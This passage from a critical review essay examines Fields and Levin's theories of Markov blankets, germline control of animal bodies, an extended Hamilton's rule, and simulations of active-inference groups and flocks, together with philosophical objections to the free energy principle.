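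Percolation theory describes how such paths appear. When links accumulate at random in a large network, they form only small clusters at first. Near a critical number of links, the clusters join and paths suddenly run across most of the network. Fields and Levin apply this in reverse. As somatic cells get better at blocking threats, links disappear, and near the critical number the blanket switches rapidly from transparent to opaque.

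Fields and Levin use this to explain why bodies have specialised cells. If three dangers can each reach only one of the protected cell's three vulnerable states, cutting three links makes the blanket opaque, but if each danger can reach all three states, it takes nine cuts. Somatic cells should therefore each specialise in one kind of threat. They admit that this is hard to achieve, because the networks inside and between real cells tend to have many long-range links.

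The percolation argument is more a suggestion than a result. A sharp threshold needs a large network, and the theory Fields and Levin borrow assumes that links come and go at random, whereas selection would favour cutting particular ones. They don't build such a network or estimate one for any animal. They plot how much of the deadly half of the grid the colonies occupied as protection increased, averaged over ten runs, but they don't identify a critical value.

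Full opacity would also kill the cell, because it would shut out food along with danger. Fields and Levin expect complete opacity only in the most challenging environments, since a good-enough solution will do elsewhere. But a useful body has to be selective, and counting paths doesn't distinguish a body that lets in sugar and keeps out toxins from one that does the opposite. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines the blanket as the set of states that mediate exchange between a system and its surroundings, which a blanket that blocks everything can't do.

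### Is the blanket a thing or a modelling tool?

The philosophical problem with blankets isn't limited to this paper. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a tool for reasoning with a statistical model. In their example, a burglar or a cat can set off a motion-sensitive alarm. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat tells you nothing more about whether the alarm went off. Movement is therefore part of the alarm's blanket in the model, though it isn't a physical boundary around the alarm. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone can't justify moving from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket.

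In a single paragraph, Fields and Levin cite Judea Pearl's definition, apply it to a network of channels around a cell, and then treat the network as a physical shield.

The best reply comes from Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*. Ramstead argues that both kinds are simply Markov blankets, one in a static model and the other in a system that changes over time. Similarly, the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers and among the real numbers, though only the real numbers include others between it and 2. Ramstead adds that a scientist can use a blanket to model an organism's boundary without claiming that nature contains such an object. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, also deny that using the principle means mistaking a model for the thing it models. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium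 statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence but concedes that the mistake "remains possible in principle". Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between the two readings.

Ramstead's reply saves the mathematics as a modelling tool, but it undermines part of Fields and Levin's explanation. They present the minimisation of prediction error as a drive that helped bring bodies into existence, and a modelling tool can't have caused that. The advantage of protected cells over exposed ones could have, and the growth equation expresses that advantage without using free energy.

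Some of the mathematics is also disputed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that published definitions of the Markov blanket are not equivalent and give counterexamples to the original version of a central result. Friston and two co-authors reply in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that some of these points are correct but none undermines the principle.

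### Can a cell live on prediction alone?

The philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, argues that the free energy principle reduces staying alive to staying stable, which a pendulum can do too. Nave compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre needs electricity to keep the voltage steady, but if the power fails, its wires and transistors stay intact and it can start again when the power returns. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes are always breaking down, so it has to take in matter and energy to rebuild them. If the supply stops for long enough, the bacterium disintegrates and cannot restart.

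The cells on Fields and Levin's grid resemble the control centre in this respect. Danger can kill them, but they can't starve, because resources affect only how often they divide.

A defender of the principle could answer that hunger is a prediction error. Fields and Levin count continued homeostasis as an organism's most basic expectation, so starvation produces a large prediction error, which a cell acts to correct by eating. This gives food a place in the theory, but it doesn't explain why a cell has to keep rebuilding itself when a thermostat doesn't, which Nave thinks a theory of life should explain.

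Nave's other main argument is about turnover. Friston had written that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket because its molecules are constantly leaving. But Nave points out that cells replace their molecules too. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* may renew its entire membrane in four to ten minutes. One could define the blanket by roles instead of molecules, for example by the concentration of glucose on each side of the membrane. Nave considers this but objects that it hides the fact that a cell depends on turnover.

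In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead proposes a way around the problem using "soft" blankets, which are not completely sealed and let material come and go. He cites proofs that the probability of finding such a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables in a system grows. This answers the argument about turnover but strengthens the one about pendulums, because if nearly every sufficiently complicated system has a blanket, having one is little evidence of being alive.

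Nave develops the case in a 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*. According to Penguin Random House's summary, some advocates of the principle once hoped to explain distinctively biological purpose but now use the principle to reject the idea. Nave thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson from how widely the principle applies. The alternative Nave discussed on the podcast Brain Inspired is *constraint closure*, the idea that the structures that channel energy in a living system, such as membranes and enzymes, depend on one another and on that energy for their own repair.

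Constraint closure describes the somatic body fairly well, because stem cells replace the somatic cells, which in turn feed and shelter the stem cells. But under constraint closure, the whole body is the thing that maintains itself, whereas Fields and Levin say that the body serves the interests of the reproductive cells.

### What the model predicts

If reproductive cells control the rest of the body, cancer is an escape from their control. Fields and Levin contrast this with the usual view that cancer cells cheat on a cooperative contract. They expect tumour cells to exploit the body as a habitat and suppress division in the surrounding tissue, and they cite studies that observed such suppression. But a cheating cell would also benefit from holding back its competitors, so this evidence fits both views. A better test would be to block the signals from stem cells without altering any genes.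 If neighbouring somatic cells then started dividing, escape would be the better description.

In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, future spore cells release chemicals that stop future stalk cells from dividing. Fields and Levin report that these chemicals also suppress division in mammalian cells. The ancestors of animals may therefore have had the means to sterilise their daughter cells. The slime mould is an imperfect example, however, because its cells gather from different places, so the stalk cells need not be the spore cells' offspring.

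Another of Fields and Levin's predictions is that nerves evolved partly to regulate cell division over long distances, because a stem cell in a large body can't control distant cells by local signals alone. They note in support that sponges lack long-distance nerves and have no regular shape, that regeneration often depends on nerves, and that a frog embryo needs its developing brain for normal muscle and nerve patterning elsewhere in the body. Nerves may well help control growth, but they can't be essential, because plants grow into regular shapes without them and animal embryos begin to take shape before their nerves work.

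Fields and Levin's last prediction is that in animals with a separate germline, the germline controls other stem cells through nerves or hormones. Its genetic interests are at risk if those cells multiply without limit. The roundworm *C. elegans* avoids the problem because its only adult stem cells are in the germline. Mammals are a harder test because they have stem cells in many other tissues. Farmers routinely castrate bulls, which removes the whole germline, and the animals' skin and gut go on renewing themselves for years. If the mammalian germline does control these stem cells, its control must be partial or mostly limited to early life.

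## How agents combine into larger agents, from germ cells to simulated flocks

A germline's descendants leave the body and those of other stem cells usually don't, so a germline would benefit from controlling the other stem cells. In *Why isn't sex optional?* (2020), Fields and Levin use this difference to explain why so many animals can reproduce only through eggs and sperm. Sponges, some flatworms and even some sea squirts can also reproduce by budding or splitting. Models suggest that occasional sex brings the genetic benefits of constant sex with much smaller drawbacks, so animals that can reproduce both ways ought to thrive. Yet mammals and most other complex animals have lost the ability to reproduce asexually.

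Fields and Levin suggest that two kinds of stem cell competed for control of reproduction. Stem cells scattered through the body can reach the next generation by rebuilding a whole animal from a fragment, while germline stem cells can reach it only as eggs or sperm. Fields and Levin call the germline cells "defectors", because they have stopped maintaining tissues and live in the gonad, where other cells shelter and feed them. This reverses the usual account, in which the potential cheats are mutant body cells and an animal keeps them out of the next generation by setting its germline aside early.

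### Hamilton's rule for cells in different states

Fields and Levin accept that, under Hamilton's standard rule, a body cell with no future of its own should help a genetically identical germ cell even at the cost of its life. But they think relatedness should also cover how similar two cells are in their current state, including which genes are active and how the cell is organised inside. They therefore propose an extended rule:

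r_cell·b − c > 0

Here r_cell is the similarity of the two cells' states. Single-cell studies of gene activity have found that germline cells are distinct from other cells in roundworms, fruit flies, zebrafish and frogs. Fields and Levin conclude that r_cell between a germ cell and most body cells is far below 1, though they give no formula for calculating it.

Suppose a body cell that helps a germ cell loses 3 offspring and gives the germ cell 10 more. If r is 1, the result is 10 − 3 = 7, so the body cell should help. If r_cell is 0.2, the result is 2 − 3 = −1, so it should not. If a signal from the germline then makes the loss look like 1, the apparent result is 2 − 1 = 1, and the body cell helps even though it still loses 3.

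Fields and Levin call such a signal deceptive, without implying that cells have intentions. A signal can also be coercive. Some cells carry receptors that trigger the cell's death if a particular molecule stops arriving, so their survival depends on whatever supplies it. Fields and Levin expect germline cells to use few resources to signal to the surrounding gonad, which then uses more to make hormones for the whole body.

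If one kind of stem cell, germline or non-germline, gains a small advantage, it can suppress the other and so increase its advantage, until the animal has only one way to reproduce. If the germline cells dominate, the animal depends on sex and cannot regrow from a fragment, whereas if the non-germline cells dominate, it reproduces only by splitting, as asexual planarians do.

Planarians provide the best evidence that such a switch exists. In some species, raising the level of the protein β-catenin in the rear half of the worm promotes the growth of gonads and stops rear fragments from regrowing a head. Lowering it has the opposite effects. One molecule can therefore shift the balance between regeneration and sexual reproduction, but these experiments don't show that the germline controls it. Fields and Levin also point out that destroying the germ cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* can double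 its lifespan. This shows that reproduction harms the body, which the standard theory also predicts, since selection will favour a body that wears out early if it leaves more offspring.

### Selection counts gene copies

A more basic problem with the extended rule is that Hamilton's r measures shared genes, not shared states. A body cell and a germ cell in the same animal may look and behave very differently, but they have the same genes apart from new mutations. In the example above, those genes gain 7 copies whatever state either cell is in, so the germline has no need to deceive a clone that already benefits from helping.

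Deception would also be hard to explain in a perfect clone. A gene that made body cells ignore a misleading signal would also be in the germline. If ignoring the signal meant fewer eggs, the gene would leave fewer copies, so selection would favour cells that respond. Like forced sterility, deception matters only once mutation has made the cells genetically different.

Fields and Levin could reply that cells inherit more than genes. In *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?* (2020), they stress that a daughter cell also inherits an organised membrane and internal skeleton from its parent. But an egg doesn't pass on the specialised state of a muscle or gut cell, so selection can't build up adaptations that promote that state.

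The idea of r_cell may still help predict how cells behave. Cells respond to signals through their receptors and active genes, so two cells in similar states may well coordinate more easily. Experimenters could test this claim about mechanism, but it would not be a new version of Hamilton's rule.

The paper on sex also weakens Fields and Levin's 2018 argument for treating the worm's neoblast as the individual. That argument assumed that an organism is the unit with the most cooperation among its cells, and that cooperation is proportional to genetic relatedness. In the paper on sex, they say they have reasons to reject both assumptions.

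### One explanation for every level

Fields and Levin explain animal bodies as a way to reduce uncertainty. In *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, they extend this explanation to every major transition from the first cells to social groups, each at a larger scale than the last.

The argument starts with a cell that can store information about its own state and signal it to others. Neighbouring cells that exchange these signals become more predictable to one another than the open water around them, so each cell reduces its uncertainty by staying close to the others. If one cell comes to live permanently inside another, each can count on the other's presence. By the same reasoning, animals should form a social group whenever they find one another more predictable than outsiders and the rest of the environment. On this view, solitary animals need a special explanation, such as the large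 range or hunting style of some carnivores.

The larger unit then becomes the environment of its parts, providing new resources and exposing them to new kinds of selection. In their 2022 paper on competency in navigating spaces, Fields and Levin propose that a whole might direct its parts by changing which actions are easiest for them, without managing each one. In a newt's kidney, several cells normally join to form the wall of a small tube. When experimenters make the cells bigger, fewer of them form the tube, and when the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to make a tube of the same width. The tube's width therefore doesn't depend on fixed instructions for each cell. This alone doesn't make the kidney an agent, since a mechanical limit on the tube's width might have the same effect.

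*Scale-Free Biology* adds that whether an interaction counts as "cooperation" or "competition" depends on the scale of description. When stronger cells replace weaker ones in a developing fruit fly, for example, the cells compete, but the replacement helps to build the fly. This complicates the comparative test of individuality, which requires measuring cooperation among cells and among bodies by the same measure.

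A weakness of the general account is that a predictable neighbour can still be harmful. Members of one species need the same food and shelter, and a neighbour may reliably eat the food first. Even Fields and Levin's explanation for solitary carnivores seems to rest on the disadvantages of sharing territory and prey. Those disadvantages may determine whether groups form, with predictability as just one possible benefit.

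Specialisation creates another difficulty because, as Fields and Levin acknowledge, a cell can predict an identical neighbour more easily than a different one. A body with many cell types therefore loses some of the predictability that was supposed to have brought its cells together. They suggest that communication makes up for this loss, but then the benefits of dividing the work must outweigh the burden of communication.

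The account predicts that evolution would produce the same transitions again if it started over. The complex cell is a hard case for this prediction because many biologists regard its origin as unique and very unlikely. Fields and Levin cite the suggestion that this impression comes from a biased sample. They propose evolving bacteria and yeast repeatedly to see which transitions recur. Such experiments could show that cells often form groups, but to find out why, the experimenters would also have to vary predictability separately from food and danger.

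### Levin's test: what goals can it pursue?

Levin uses a different test in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019). A self is a set of parts that work together towards a goal, meaning a state that they restore by detecting and correcting errors. Its boundary depends on how far away in space and time it can measure and try to affect events. A tick has a small boundary because it responds to little beyond its immediate surroundings. A dog has a larger one, but nobody can get it to care about events two weeks away. Humans can work towards goals that lie decades ahead.

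Levin argues that a cell in a healthy body is just as selfish as a cancer cell, but serves a larger self. Electrical signals between neighbouring cells lead them to pursue goals at the scale of an organ or body, and a cell that loses this contact goes back to pursuing its own goals. In genetically normal tadpoles, experimenters made pigment cells spread like a melanoma by changing the voltage of certain other cells. This happened in only some of the animals, but in each of those, all the pigment cells changed together. Levin treats this as a group decision, but a single signal that reached every pigment cell could produce the same pattern without any group-level goal.

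By this criterion, a planarian would be a self, because it restores a whole body of the right shape, a goal far larger than a neoblast. The two-headed worms support this, since they suggest that the target shape belongs to the worm's tissues as a whole. A neoblast would also be a self, with smaller goals such as keeping its own chemistry steady. These conclusions are inferred from the criterion, and Levin himself discusses the two-headed worms to show that a body plan can be rewritten.

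Levin's criterion doesn't directly contradict the 2018 conclusion, because he presents it as independent of evolutionary and genetic definitions. But under the comparative test, at most one of the cell, the worm and the population can be an individual, whereas under Levin's all three can be.

Levin's test also requires someone to decide what a system's goals are. Levin would choose the description that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. This is a sensible way to do experiments, but it makes the boundary of a self depend partly on what the experimenter wants to predict.

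### Does a group have the same model as its members?

If groups are agents, it should be possible to work out how a group's model of the world relates to its members' models. Two recent studies simulate groups of active inference agents. Neither is by Fields or Levin, though Friston co-authored the first, and Giovanni Pezzulo, who co-authored the second, has published with Levin.

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, had groups of 4, 8, 16 and 100 simulated agents play a gambling game. One of three slot-machine arms gave the usually preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the other two gave it 20%. In each round, a simple sensor passed the last result to the members, every member voted for an arm, and a vote counter combined the votes into one choice. The members already knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn.

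Waade and colleagues then treated the whole group as one player. Using only the results it received and the choices it made, they estimated its *action precision*, which is how consistently an agent chooses the option it judges best. They ran four versions of the experiment:

| Members | How votes become a choice | Group's estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Random, in proportion to votes | Same as the members' |
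| Different precision | Random, in proportion to votes | Rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| Different precision | Most votes wins | Rises much faster, especially in large groups |
| Different preferences | Random, in proportion to votes | Much lower |

The voting rule affects whether a large group cancels out its members' errors. Suppose each of 100 members votes for the best arm half the time and for each of the other two a quarter of the time. If the group chooses at random in proportion to the votes, it also picks the best arm half the time. If the arm with the most votes always wins, the group picks the best arm more than 99% of the time, so it looks far more decisive even though its members are the same.

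When members want different outcomes, their votes conflict and the group's choices look imprecise, even if every member is sure of its own choice. The low estimate is therefore ambiguous. Waade and colleagues note that the method cannot distinguish a player with no preference from one with very low precision, because the two can behave identically. The method also worked poorly for precision values above 1, where choices are so consistent that a further increase makes no visible difference.

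This result supports a limited version of the claim that agents combine into larger agents. The same type of model can describe a group and its members, at least when they all face the same task. But Waade and colleagues arranged the group's boundary by hand, and its sensor and vote counter followed fixed rules, so the study doesn't show that agents form larger agents by themselves.

Waade and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the free energy of the group, measured with the group's own model, equals the sum of its members' free energies. This matters for Fields and Levin's general account because, if the two differ, a transition could reduce uncertainty for the whole while increasing it for some of the parts. Fields and Levin would then have to explain why those parts stay.

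### What a flock knows

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, let the group form by itself. They put 100 simulated birds on a 10-by-10 grid, one per square. Each bird chose one of four directions by inferring the general heading of its eight neighbours. Patches of birds facing the same way soon formed, and the researchers identified a Markov blanket around a flock. Some birds acted as the flock's senses, others as its means of action and the rest as its interior.

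They then made a "predator" appear briefly at a random place at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and again somewhere else at step 35. Birds that sensed it became stressed and turned at random, and the stress spread to their neighbours by the same rule both times. Maisto and colleagues ran this 500 times, leaving out 32 runs in which the birds had not calmed down before the second attack. Alignment broke down faster after the second attack, which they interpret as a faster collective response.

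They measured how much information the flock's headings carried about which quarter of the grid the predator had appeared in. They were looking for *synergistic* information, which two birds carry together but neither carries alone. Suppose two birds face the same way whenever the predator is on the left and different ways whenever it is on the right. If each bird's heading is otherwise random, looking at one bird tells you nothing about the predator, but comparing the two tells you which side it is on.

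On average across 1,000 runs and all 4,950 possible pairs, single birds carried no detectable information about the predator, while pairs carried detectable synergistic information after the second attack but not after the first. Pairs of adjacent birds carried it after both attacks, pairs three or five squares apart carried it only after the second, and pairs seven squares apart carried it after neither.

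"Knows" is too strong a word here. A researcher can learn something about the predator by comparing two birds, but nothing in the simulation uses that information to locate the predator. The flock responds faster only in that it breaks apart sooner, and the study doesn't measure whether this helps any bird survive.

The order in the flock may also be enough to explain the results, without the flock being an agent. If nearly all the birds face north before an attack, two birds facing different ways are a sign of a disturbance nearby, but the same two headings are weak evidence of one if the birds were already facing in random directions. The early attack came while the birds were still lining up, which would delay any visible loss of alignment. The analysis also used every pair on the grid, including birds outside the flock's blanket, so the information isn't specific to the flock.

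The study shows that a collection can carry information that its members individually lack, but to be an agent, the collection would also have to use that information. Maisto and colleagues call the knowledge implicit, and say that the flock in effect is a model of its collective behaviour rather than having one.

### What follows for groups of agents in general

What a group does depends on how its members' choices combine as well as on what the members want. Waade and colleagues showed this only for the consistency of choices. Extending it to aims is a fairly safe inference, because the way a group combines votes also affects whose preferences win. If 60 members always vote for one option and 40 for another, a group that follows the majority will never choose the second option, but a group that chooses in proportion to votes will choose it 40% of the time.

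Members may also cooperate because others control or deceive them. Fields and Levin say this about cells, and they say more generally that the communication holding a larger unit together can be coercive. The objection about gene copies doesn't rule this out for most groups, since their members aren't clones and can gain at one another's expense. So the members of a group that works smoothly may not share interests, though this is again an inference. A better test of shared interests would be to remove the signal or threat and see whether the members still help.

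A stable whole can also contain competing parts. Fields and Levin describe living things as agents within agents that cooperate and compete within and across levels. Levin also applies the idea to machines, writing in 2019 that robots don't get anything like cancer because they usually consist of reliable but very simple parts. He predicted that more adaptable robots would need parts with goals of their own, and that some of those parts would occasionally defect.

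In the 2022 paper, Fields and Levin ask how a system could find evidence that it is part of a larger agent that is shaping its options. They suggest that the system may never be able to work out the larger agent's goals, but leave this as an open problem. If they are right, knowing everything that a group's members believe about it would not be enough to establish what the group is doing.
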